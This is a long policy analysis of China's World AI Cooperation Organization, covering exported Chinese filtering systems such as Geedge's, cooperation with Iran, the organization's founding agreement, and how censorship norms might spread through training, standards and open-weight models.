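HRIC's second essay, on surveillance and filtering inside China, is two paragraphs long and does not mention WAICO. It describes a technique for identifying which apps a phone is running, and how the Great Firewall has become better at recognizing the tools people use to get around it. HRIC gives no example of either being exported. Other researchers have documented sales of Chinese filtering systems to foreign governments, which are stronger evidence of export than HRIC's remark about AI models.

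### Identifying apps from a phone's emissions

The electric currents in a phone change as its components work, and these changes give off weak electromagnetic fields. Playing a video uses the hardware differently from sending a text message, so the two produce different patterns. Someone with a sensor near a phone can record many examples of each and train a program to tell the two activities apart, without unlocking the phone or breaking its encryption.

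Researchers at the People's Public Security University of China, which trains police officers, tried this on an iPhone 15 Pro, a Xiaomi 15 Pro and an Oppo Reno 13. Their program identified apps and functions, including Douyin, WeChat video calls and text messaging, with up to 99.07 percent accuracy, according to *Chinese researchers find a peephole to any smartphone* (Kong, 2026). The journal Radioengineering published the work on 22 May. The method also recognizes some of the user's actions, and could indicate that someone made a video call but not what the callers said.

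This is a laboratory result, and police are not known to use the method. The phrase "any smartphone" in Kong's headline overstates a test of three models, and 99.07 percent was the best score, not the average. Low-frequency fields fade quickly with distance, so an officer would probably have to bring a sensor close to the phone, and other electronics nearby could interfere. The researchers present the method as a way to corroborate other evidence in an investigation. The idea is not specific to China. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2019) discussed using such emissions in digital forensics but found a shortage of reliable tools. HRIC is suitably careful, writing that the technique "could" give the police another source of information.

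### Recognizing particular VPNs

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere, often abroad, so a filter in between sees a connection to that server but not the websites the user visits. HRIC reports that, according to leaked documents, the Great Firewall has become much better at identifying mainstream circumvention tools and can now tell which VPN someone is using. HRIC's summary is the only basis for this claim, and it does not name the documents, their source or the VPNs concerned, so the size of the improvement is impossible to judge.

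Filters can recognize a VPN mainly by checking the server's address against a list or by looking for distinctive features in the data a program sends when it opens a connection. The second method relies on deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as well as its destination. A censor that can tell VPNs apart can block popular circumvention tools without cutting off the encrypted connections that companies need. HRIC adds that the authorities could see which services still work and target those next.

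Other leaked files make the claim more credible. They come from Geedge Networks, a Beijing company that builds filtering systems for China and foreign governments. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that they include software for discovering VPN servers, a list of servers belonging to the commercial service NordVPN, and separate files on circumvention tools for Myanmar and Pakistan. The paper also describes a Geedge program that takes VPN apps apart to find characteristics a filter could block. The files became public in September 2025, so they cannot confirm a later upgrade. HRIC does not say whether its documents come from the same leak.

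### What Geedge sold

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist nicknamed the "father of the Great Firewall", founded Geedge in 2018. More than 100,000 of its internal documents leaked in 2024. Journalists and researchers from several organizations spent almost a year examining them, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). One of the groups, InterSecLab, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth country it could not identify.

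Internet providers install the system in their networks, where it can inspect their customers' traffic. According to InterSecLab's list of functions, quoted in OSNews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools*, an operator can block a website or VPN, slow down a service, locate mobile phone users in real time and analyze traffic in the area of a protest. The system can also infect users with malware and give them reputation scores based on what they do online. Each customer may have used only some of these functions. The table lists the uses that Global Voices reports.

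| Government | Work began | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Around 2019 | Monitoring public debate while the president promised to listen to civil society |
| Ethiopia | Around 2021 | Detecting and responding to unrest after war broke out in Tigray |
| Pakistan | 2023 | Monitoring traffic and blocking circumvention tools |
| Myanmar | 2023 | Helping the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp |

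In Myanmar, operators reportedly monitor as many as 81 million connections at once, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*. A single phone can open dozens of connections, so this is not the number of people monitored.

Geedge's involvement continues after a sale. InterSecLab found that Geedge employees in China manage the systems remotely, and that the company shares data about its clients' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* points out that software updates can give customers new features, including functions that Geedge first tested inside China. China promotes cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state should decide how the internet is run on its territory. Yet a government that buys from Geedge gains control over its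 citizens' traffic while giving a foreign company access to it.

Geedge is a private company, but its links to the Chinese state go beyond the laboratory. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a set of slides on the Pakistani case, cites Chinese media coverage of a speech about the company's origins. According to that coverage, Fang started Geedge while doing research at a state-owned electronics group, to sell Great Firewall technology as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects. This suggests that exports were planned from the start, but it does not establish that the government ordered or approved each sale. Global Voices goes beyond this evidence in concluding that the Chinese government itself is turning its model of political control into a business.

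### How researchers checked the leak

Amnesty International had found public information about a Geedge vice-president's meeting in Pakistan before it saw the leaked documents. The documents mentioned several meetings, which Amnesty confirmed through open sources. It also found trade records showing that a Chinese state-owned company shipped servers to a Pakistani firm, and similar-looking servers appear in screenshots from Pakistan. An internal page from December 2023 lists the sites where the system was present, including a landing station for undersea cables.

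Activists published the whole collection, 572 gibibytes of files, on 11 September 2025, allowing people outside the original investigation to examine it. Researchers have since built a working copy of Geedge's firewall from the leaked source code. Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million internet domains from the files and tested each one 25 times from inside China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They found 113,796 blocked in Pakistan, 3,131 in Myanmar and 299 in Algeria. About 94 percent of the blocked domains found across the four countries were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers use most.

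These matches are weaker evidence of Geedge's role than they seem from the numbers alone. The files contain few actual blocklists, which Geedge treats as customer data, and many domains come from monitored traffic or internal research. A match means that a country blocks a site that appears in Geedge's files, but another company's equipment may be doing the blocking. Much of the filtering may not be political, since one file of adult websites contained 24,219 of the blocked domains. Pakistan is the best-documented case. Sheffey and colleagues could not run tests in Kazakhstan or Ethiopia, so the evidence for those two countries depends more on the company's own documents.

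### Western companies in Pakistan and Myanmar

The Canadian company Sandvine, not a Chinese supplier, provided the technology for Pakistan's first national firewall in 2018, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Sandvine pulled out in 2023 under pressure from American sanctions, and Geedge replaced it, at first reusing some of Sandvine's hardware. The system also uses equipment from the American company Niagara Networks and software from France's Thales. Pakistan intercepts calls and messages with a separate system built by Utimaco of Germany and Datafusion of the United Arab Emirates. Amnesty International estimates that this system lets the authorities spy on more than four million people at a time.

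Amnesty contacted 20 companies about its findings. Only Niagara and AppLogic Networks (formerly Sandvine) answered, although Utimaco and Datafusion had replied to earlier questions. Geedge and the Pakistani government did not respond. German and Canadian export authorities acknowledged Amnesty's letters but did not answer its questions.

Thales's software checks whether a customer's licence for Geedge's products is still valid. Amnesty's slides describe it as essential to running Geedge's machines, but Thales told the investigators that Geedge's software works without it and that it has nothing to do with surveillance. The leaked documents indicate that Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar that had received Danish, Norwegian and British investment, installed Geedge's equipment in its data centres. Global Voices reports that Frontiir denies helping with censorship or surveillance.

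Pakistan already wanted a firewall before the Chinese company Geedge entered the market. When American pressure led Sandvine to leave, Pakistan still wanted one, and Geedge took over the work. Western export controls can therefore keep Western companies out without ending the filtering, particularly when Chinese companies face no comparable pressure at home.

### Chinese technology in Iran

*Tightening the Net* (ARTICLE 19, 2026) covers more than a decade of digital cooperation between China and Iran. It was released in February, a month after Iran cut its population off from the global internet during mass protests. The study traces the cooperation back to at least 2010, when Iran began serious work on its National Information Network, a domestic internet under close state control. It names the Chinese companies ZTE, Huawei, Tiandy and Hikvision as suppliers of network or surveillance technology.

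The best-documented sale is also among the oldest. *Autocrats Are Collaborating on Next-Generation Internet Controls*, by the study's lead author, Caster, describes a $130 million contract that ZTE signed with Iran's main telecommunications company in 2010 to begin nationwide monitoring. Reuters reporter Stechlow (2012), in *Chinese firm helps Iran spy on citizens*, drew on contract documents and described the surveillance system as one part of a larger order for network equipment, so the system itself cost less than $130 million. Caster told RFE/RL, in *Chinese Tech Offers Blueprint For Iran's Digital Crackdown, New Report Says*, that sanctions had made later transfers more difficult and that many analysts thought suppliers such as Huawei had become more cautious, but that transfers seemed to be continuing.

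China's part in the January shutdown is much less certain. *China Played Key Role in Iran's Digital Crackdown on Protesters, Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) treats it as a finding of the study, but Caster writes that the direct role of Chinese organizations in the recent shutdowns is unclear. Iran also disrupted the satellite internet service Starlink, most likely with a Russian-made jamming system, according to Caster.

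ARTICLE 19 argues that China also supplied a model of governance. Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace resembles the Cyberspace Administration of China, and Iranian officials have openly called for learning from Beijing. According to Iran International's *China's digital playbook helps shape Iran's online repression* (2026), the study adds that Iran's support for cyber sovereignty has helped make censorship seem normal in international forums, which is similar to HRIC's fear about AI. But Caster concedes that little public information exists about contacts between the two regulators, and told RFE/RL that there was "no smoking gun" for China's role in creating the National Information Network, partly because both governments are secretive. The Iranian officials' public praise for the Chinese model is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how much they would have done without it.

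### Chinese pressure on critics abroad

China can also limit discussion abroad without selling any equipment. *China's transnational interference threatens digital rights globally* (Impiombato and Chang, 2026), a comment published by the Berlin China-research institute MERICS, describes an AI-generated harassment campaign against Laura Harth, a Europe-based researcher who had helped expose Chinese police stations overseas. The campaign, made public in May 2026, used sexualized images, and Impiombato and Chang attribute it to Beijing.

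They also discuss the cancellation of RightsCon, Access Now's digital-rights conference in Zambia. They say Zambia's government cancelled it, reportedly under pressure from China, a major investor in Zambian mining and infrastructure. The programme was to include sessions on Chinese "digital authoritarian practices", so the cancellation prevented criticism of China as well as discussion of other topics.

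Impiombato and Chang argue that China's reported pressure gave Zambia's authoritarian-leaning government a convenient excuse to obstruct human-rights activists while deflecting the blame. Zambia also uses Huawei's "Safe City" surveillance systems, as do Zimbabwe, Kenya and Uganda. Governments can have their own reasons for accepting Chinese technology or demands, which makes it hard to tell how much of the resulting repression to attribute to Beijing.

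### Customers that later joined WAICO

All four of Geedge's known foreign government customers signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026, and Iran signed on 31 July. WAICO can't have caused the sales, which came first and went through companies and bilateral deals. Governments on good terms with Beijing are probably more likely both to buy Chinese systems and to join a Chinese-led organization, which could explain the overlap between customers and signatories without any link between the sales and WAICO. Chinese surveillance technology also reaches countries outside WAICO, such as Zimbabwe and Uganda, which were not among the 37 states that had signed by August.

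The sales also differ from HRIC's prediction in whose rules are applied. HRIC fears that other countries will come to accept China's political rules for AI, whereas governments that buy Geedge's equipment can set their own rules and do not need to adopt China's list of forbidden subjects. InterSecLab found that Geedge's censorship rules can vary by region, and Pakistan's telecommunications regulator has justified its blocking on grounds that include morality and incitement to hatred.

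Several WAICO members have already acquired Chinese tools for controlling information, so they might also buy similar controls for AI if offered them. This makes one part of HRIC's concern more plausible. Before the launch, Caster named the proposed organization among the Chinese-backed forums where cooperation between authoritarian governments could thrive. But those members bought filtering systems for years without WAICO. To show that the organization makes a difference, critics would need evidence such as a WAICO training course that led a government to adopt a new rule on political content.

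## What the founding agreement says and how norms could spread through WAICO

WAICO could add to the trade in filtering systems, or help Chinese AI rules spread, if its treaty gives members new ways to influence one another.

In May, Basu (2026) called WAICO's functions and operation unclear in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, the Carnegie Endowment essay described earlier. On 4 August, almost three weeks after the founding agreement was signed, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS wrote that little was known about how the organization would work or who would pay for it. Both statements are now out of date. Later in August, Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, published an account of the agreement's main articles, covering its purposes, voting rules, funding and terms of withdrawal.

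### What WAICO may do

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. The first is to develop and apply AI with a "human-centric approach" and make it available to all. The others are to expand international cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not, and to address AI's risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists six functions:

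- building a platform that matches supply and demand among members
- increasing cooperation on capacity building, meaning training, technology and advice for states that lack them
- aligning and coordinating members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- strengthening scientific cooperation and encouraging an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
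- cooperating with other international organizations

The civilian limit excludes weapons, but presumably not police surveillance or the filtering of chatbots' answers. The third function allows WAICO to help members bring their "governance rules" closer together. It matters most for HRIC's concern because those rules could include rules on political content. Magliveras cites no article that obliges members to change their laws, and the only specific duty of members in Magliveras's account is to pay annual contributions.

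Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO will one day produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That would go far beyond aligning and coordinating, and Magliveras does not explain where WAICO would get the power to do it.

### Votes, money and participants

WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chairperson at an annual plenary session, with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and can set up subsidiary bodies. It decides by consensus where possible. If consensus fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend.

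Magliveras calculates that 13 states could pass a decision in an organization of 29. The correct number is 14, since 13 is less than two-thirds of the 20 members needed for a quorum. The table gives the minimum number of votes needed for three sizes of membership, assuming no member abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass with a bare quorum | Votes to pass if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
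| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras mentions no veto or weighted vote for China. In an organization of 38 members, China would therefore need at least 17 other states to vote with it to pass a contested proposal, even at the smallest meeting the rules allow.

The position could be very different at the start, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China ratified in November and Russia's government has approved acceptance, so a third state could soon bring it into force. Magliveras warns that a three-member WAICO could take decisions with a single vote in favour, but this could happen only if just one other state were present and it abstained. A more practical worry is that the first few members could write the Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations before Brazil or Senegal had a vote.

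The Council sets annual contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and one more for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects and accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes. If enough members agreed, an AI company that hopes to sell to members could therefore help fund WAICO, which matches suppliers with buyers.

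Membership is open to all states without political conditions, although the Council must approve applications. A state that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice. Magliveras mentions no observers and no formal role for companies, researchers or civil-society groups. The Council could still include them through its subsidiary bodies or rules of procedure. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 welcomed contributions from companies, universities, civil groups and individual citizens, and outside groups could cite it to argue for a place at WAICO.

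### Human rights and the "people-centred" approach

The purposes and functions that Magliveras lists do not include human rights, freedom of expression or privacy. These terms could still appear in the preamble, which the account does not cover. A mention there would help in interpreting the agreement but would not by itself give WAICO a task.

The agreement refers to human rights indirectly. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organization will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Under Article 1 of the Charter, these include promoting respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms for all. A member that wanted to discuss political censorship at WAICO could cite this. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, summarizes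 the agreement slightly differently. It refers to the Charter's principles, which are in Article 2 and include the sovereign equality of states. Members that prefer to avoid the subject of censorship would probably stress these principles.

Xinhua also reports that WAICO will follow a "people-centered approach", which appears to be the same idea that Magliveras calls "human-centric". The Global AI Governance Initiative gives the fullest official explanation of the phrase. It ties the approach to the common well-being of humanity, provided that developers protect the safety of society and respect *renlei quanyi*, the "rights and interests of humanity". The usual Chinese term for human rights is *renquan*. *Quanyi* is broader and also covers interests such as those of consumers, and here it belongs to humanity as a whole. An individual user would therefore find it hard to base a complaint on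 that wording if a chatbot refused to answer a question.

Xi used the phrase again at the 2026 conference, calling on countries to take a people-centred approach so that AI would promote shared prosperity and common security (People's Daily, 2026). Few governments would object to either aim, but applying them becomes difficult when a government believes that an accurate answer threatens security. A Chinese official could defend a chatbot's silence about 4 June 1989 as people-centred because it protects social stability, while a Brazilian judge could call the same silence a violation of the user's rights. The phrase does not settle which of them is right or who gets to decide.

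Democracies use similar language. The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI had a principle on "human-centred values", but it also called for those who build and use AI to respect human rights and democratic values. That addition lets people compare a government's conduct with an existing body of law, instead of leaving each government to decide for itself what serves its people.

### How other international texts treat rights

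The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has human rights, democracy and the rule of law in its full title. Countries that join must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI is consistent with their human-rights obligations. They must also protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form opinions freely. The convention has gaps of its own, since it exempts national security and lets governments choose how to deal with private companies.

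The comparison is also uneven. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organization whose convention limits what governments may do with AI, while the WAICO agreement sets up an institution for cooperation. Such treaties often focus on the service the institution will provide, so the absence of a rights clause would not be unusual in itself.

UN texts on AI and development are a fairer comparison, because China and its partners accepted them. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-proposed resolution on using AI for sustainable development. In it, governments affirmed that the rights people have offline must also be protected online, including throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and called on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human-rights law. The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted that September, combines measures to close digital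 divides with human-rights commitments, including one to refrain from internet shutdowns.

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution on AI, sponsored by China and also passed by consensus. Basu describes it as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. When China and its partners drafted the WAICO agreement, they could have borrowed language on both development and rights that every UN member had already accepted. They gave WAICO development aims but left rights out of its listed purposes. That choice is better textual evidence for the critics than the vague phrase "people-centred".

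The omission does not release any member from its existing obligations, but an official at WAICO who wants to discuss censorship has no agenda item to cite.

### Cyber sovereignty

Cyber sovereignty is the claim that each state should run the internet on its own territory, and part of it is uncontroversial. Germany applies its ban on Holocaust denial to websites, and the European Union regulates AI systems sold in its market. The disagreement is over outside limits on that power. A government that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must answer to the Human Rights Committee for its restrictions on speech. Chinese officials often reject outside criticism as interference in internal affairs.

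Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, argues that cyber sovereignty leads to digital governance that is "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". A claim to sovereignty does not cancel a treaty, but in practice human-rights law depends heavily on governments and outside groups raising objections. If WAICO's members agree to respect one another's choices and meet without civil-society groups, objections become less likely.

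The Global AI Governance Initiative applies the principle to AI by stating that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty, follow its laws and accept its jurisdiction. It also opposes using technological advantages to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' social systems and social order. On this basis, an American company that runs a chatbot in Shanghai must follow Chinese censorship rules. A government could also describe a foreign chatbot's accurate answer about a protest as a threat to its social order.

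The same rules also limit China. A Chinese company in Nairobi would have to follow Kenyan law, including Kenya's constitutional protection of free expression. If Kimi answered a question about Kenyan politics with a statement of Chinese policy, as CEIAS found it did for other countries, Kenya could object that a foreign product was influencing its public. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that the original plan for WAICO likewise let each member develop AI according to its own circumstances.

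Because WAICO's doctrine of sovereignty lets every state choose its own rules, it is better suited to helping governments justify their own restrictions than to getting them all to adopt China's. A government that already wants to restrict what chatbots say about its president, for example, could cite the doctrine in its defence. That would be a form of the normalization that HRIC fears, even though the censored subjects would differ from country to country.

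### Caster and Blablová on what an institution adds

Caster argues that WAICO could spread Chinese approaches even without a censorship clause in its treaty. Institutions gradually influence what counts as good international practice by bringing governments together, training officials, setting technical standards, coordinating research and building lasting networks. In Caster's view, WAICO doesn't have to replace any existing body, because once Chinese approaches become familiar there, members can promote them in more influential forums.

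This is a realistic account of how international organizations work. The OECD has long influenced national policy through regular meetings and non-binding recommendations. But any WAICO member could influence others this way. South African or Brazilian officials could use the same meetings to argue for privacy law or independent courts. China has advantages as host and main supplier of technology, though the consensus rule gives other members some ability to resist. Caster accepts that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful".

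In the same CEIAS collection, Blablová argues instead that it may be a mistake to treat WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body, because governance and standards are only one part of its work. On present evidence, it looks like a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and it is vague, like other recent Chinese initiatives. Blablová thinks it may be more useful to China as a source of partners, support at the UN and openings for Chinese technology.

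Official statements since then fit this reading. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Xinhua. He also mentioned a fair system of global AI governance, but as a broader goal.

Caster expects norms to spread through training and contacts, while Blablová expects them to spread through infrastructure and models more than through documents. Neither argument relies on WAICO publishing a code of censorship. The two disagree mainly about how much the organization adds. It adds very little if the Secretariat puts its name on seminars that China would have held anyway. Caster's argument is much stronger if the Secretariat runs its own programmes and brings the same officials together every year. The first budgets and work plans should make it clearer which of these is happening.

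### Training officials

*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) and *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* (Policy Circle) describe Xi's promise as 5,000 individual places over five years, which supports HRIC's figure over Tsering Passang's. The promise is China's, whether or not WAICO helps to carry it out, and China did not reserve the places for WAICO members. If all of them went to the 37 members other than China, each country would receive about 27 a year on average, which could reach most of the officials who work on AI in Lesotho or Dominica but would make little difference in Indonesia.

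Training can pass on approaches to regulation as well as technical skills. An official whose country has no AI law might come home with a model registration form, a list of risks and a contact at a regulator in Beijing. If the list came from the Chinese national standard, its first group of risks would include subversion and harm to the national image. The official's government would still have to decide whether to use it, but a ministry with few staff and a tight deadline may prefer an existing text to writing its own.

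There is good evidence that such programmes exist. Basu names the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Centre, which opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and a China-Laos centre for AI innovation. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand and consolidate this network. Policy Circle reports that China is also proposing centres with ASEAN, the African Union and Latin American countries. Wu (2026) reports in *World AI Conference*, written for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, that Fudan University launched a visiting-scholar programme for the Global South at the Shanghai conference.

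A course could cover crop forecasting, content control or both, so the number of places and centres does not show what participants learn. Syllabuses, speaker lists and handouts would be much better evidence, and researchers could request them in member states with freedom-of-information laws, such as Brazil and South Africa.

Developing countries may also have fewer alternatives now, and an official who accepts a place in Shanghai may have received no other offer. Basu writes that the Trump administration has withdrawn from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which supports training. The administration has also cut the State Department's staff and budget for digital diplomacy.

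### Technical standards

Some AI standards deal with compatibility, such as the format two systems use to exchange data, while others describe how to test whether a system is safe. A country could adopt a Chinese data format without affecting political speech. Safety tests pose more risk to political speech because someone has to decide which answers are unsafe, and the Chinese standard classifies some political answers as unsafe.

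WAICO's treaty covers standards but does not distinguish between these types. Magliveras writes that members will "align and coordinate" them, while RCC describes the function as harmonizing standards and ensuring that systems work together. Neither mentions a procedure for adopting a WAICO standard. International standards are still written mainly at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union, where Western governments and companies also take part. WAICO could help members agree on a position before they go there.

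The wording is older than WAICO. In 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a grouping led by China and Russia, agreed to strengthen coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. WAICO's functions list the same three items. The earlier text also placed this coordination "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". All of the grouping's ten members except India have signed the WAICO agreement. The overlap supports Blablová's view that WAICO gathers existing cooperation, but WAICO also extends the same formula to countries outside the grouping, such as Brazil, Senegal and Malaysia.

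Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that as Beijing's regulatory standards spread, Chinese companies will export their models more easily, while American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. This is plausible, since a company that has already passed a test at home has an advantage in other countries that adopt the same test. Their concern is American competitiveness, and a rule can disadvantage American companies without restricting anyone's speech.

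Critics could compare new AI standards in member states with the Chinese one to find out whether political rules are spreading. A shared prohibition on harming the "national image", or the same minimum numbers of keywords and test questions, would be hard to explain as coincidence. Shared headings such as "safety" or "data quality" would be weak evidence, because they appear in standards everywhere. Even with a close match, investigators would still have to establish whether the text came through WAICO, a bilateral agreement or an official who found it independently.

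### Open-weight models and infrastructure

WAICO's treaty supports this route through its platform for matching supply with demand and its open-source ecosystem. China is by far the largest AI supplier among the members, so the platform is likely to direct many buyers to Chinese products.

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, writes in the CEIAS collection that Chinese companies release capable open-weight models in the hope that these will become the standard choice worldwide. The models appeal to poorer countries, where price and access matter more than a slightly better benchmark score. But companies can hardly charge a lasting premium for something that anyone can copy. García Herrero doubts that they will earn enough to keep competing, and if they don't, the supply of free models could shrink.

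Blablová suggests that adopting these models might gradually lead countries towards China's governance and safety principles. The process could begin when a ministry builds a public-service chatbot on a Chinese model. Its contractor might also use the supplier's filters and test questions because they are ready and work well together. Officials would get used to what the system permits and might later write AI rules that describe the system they already had. Each step is possible, but a government could stop at any of them, and Blablová does not cite a country that has gone through them all.

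Basu adds that a model from a Chinese company might censor content about the right to protest wherever it is deployed. The tests described earlier support this only in part, because most of Qwen's refusals disappeared when the model ran on American servers. A ministry with enough expertise can also retrain a model it has downloaded.

A data centre ties its owner to the supplier for longer than a downloaded model does, because it needs maintenance, spare parts and software updates for many years and is harder to replace. Basu writes that Huawei and similar companies hold critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives Beijing leverage over how those systems operate and which standards they follow. There are also allegations that China has used backdoors in such equipment for espionage. Governments buy it mainly because it is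 often cheaper and easier to install than Western alternatives.

Useful practices could spread the same way. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into giving dangerous answers than comparable Western models. If WAICO persuaded developers to test for such failures more rigorously, users in many countries would benefit. Members could press for such testing without accepting the political part of China's tests.

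### Votes and drafting at the UN

Basu expects China to use WAICO to build an early consensus on AI governance and then coordinate members' positions at the UN. Blablová similarly foresees a standing group of supporters. The 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's 193 member states, could not pass a contested General Assembly resolution alone, but they could affect its wording. The Assembly adopted both of its 2024 resolutions on AI without a vote, and diplomats seeking consensus often remove or soften phrases that a large group dislikes.

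China already had a larger group for this purpose, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it chairs with Zambia. Basu describes the group as comprising eighty countries and UN entities. WAICO is smaller, but it will have a treaty, a budget, a permanent staff and an annual meeting, which would make it easier to prepare shared positions in advance.

WAICO could also take part in UN discussions under its own name. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026, and an international scientific panel on AI supports the UN's work. Magliveras asks how these bodies could leave WAICO out if it had developed serious rules of its own. Neither body can make binding law, so WAICO would be influencing their language and priorities. Magliveras has a very low opinion of the UN's record on AI, and so may overestimate how easily a newcomer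 could fill the gap.

Caster argues in the CEIAS collection that China prefers the multilateral parts of the UN system to multistakeholder ones such as the Internet Governance Forum. In the week of the WAICO launch, China presented a position paper to a UN body on digital security that promoted cyber sovereignty and each state's right to choose its own AI technology. A government worried about American export controls could support that right for practical reasons, but Caster sees it as a way to legitimize authoritarian technology as an alternative to systems based on rights.

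Basu doubts that China will fully win over developing countries, and wrote in May that they had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. The signing in July made that observation out of date, but the reasons for doubt remain. Many of these governments want Chinese technology and also value human-rights safeguards, and a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on internet governance did not win their full agreement. Basu also accepts that controls on online content have spread mainly for domestic political reasons, in democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as in authoritarian states. Some WAICO members may therefore vote with China because they already agree with it.

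Earlier votes and statements provide a baseline for telling these explanations apart. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on human rights in the context of digital technologies. When governments negotiate the next one, observers can check whether WAICO members try to weaken passages they previously accepted, and whether they use the same wording to do it. A change of position by Brazil, Senegal or South Africa would reveal more than another objection from China or Russia.

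## The case for WAICO made by China, the UN and member states

WAICO's supporters focus mainly on access to AI. A few countries and companies hold the best models, most of the computing power and much of the expertise, and they also have the most say over the rules. Supporters argue that an organization that spreads the technology and brings poorer states into the negotiations would correct this imbalance.

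### What China offers

In *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version of his 17 July speech, Xi calls for "a symphony of international cooperation" in AI instead of a solo performance by one country. He warns against "creating new historical injustice" and promises help for developing countries, including training places, AI centres with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

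Foreign Minister Wang Yi met UN Secretary-General António Guterres the same day and gave three purposes for WAICO. *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them as developing AI that benefits people, helping the Global South keep pace, and supporting the UN's leading role in the field.

Independent evidence indicates that governments want this kind of help. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in early July. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written for the Asia Society, that governments gave priority to capacity building, while most non-governmental groups put safety first. Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy,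 that China's offer to protect countries from exclusion probably matters more in places without leading AI labs, which means most of the world.

China also presents AI as a public good. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the term to AI in general, and Xi said China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI". Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Open-weight models nearly fit this definition, because a university in Dakar can copy one without depriving anybody, and the developer can't take the copy back.

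Running the model still requires chips and electricity, and the developer can keep its next model closed. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, though the heads of Chinese labs told Graylin they faced no government pressure to stop publishing weights. A country that relies on free Chinese models therefore depends on future decisions by Beijing and the companies.

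Demand for the models is high. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months. Google's Gemma had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's Llama 227 million. These periods may not match, and downloads don't measure the number of users, because one user or automated system can download a model many times. The figures still support HRIC's claim that Chinese models are spreading, for which HRIC gave no figures.

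Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees this popularity as an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. Her view is compatible with the official account, because a free model can help a health ministry and also make it more likely to buy Chinese servers later.

The offer also includes safety. Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS notes in the forum that this was his first known reference specifically to the risk of losing control of AI, but adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice they understood "safety" as security and control of information, so a member that joins for help with dangerous AI may find that Chinese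 officials have other priorities.

### The right to choose a path

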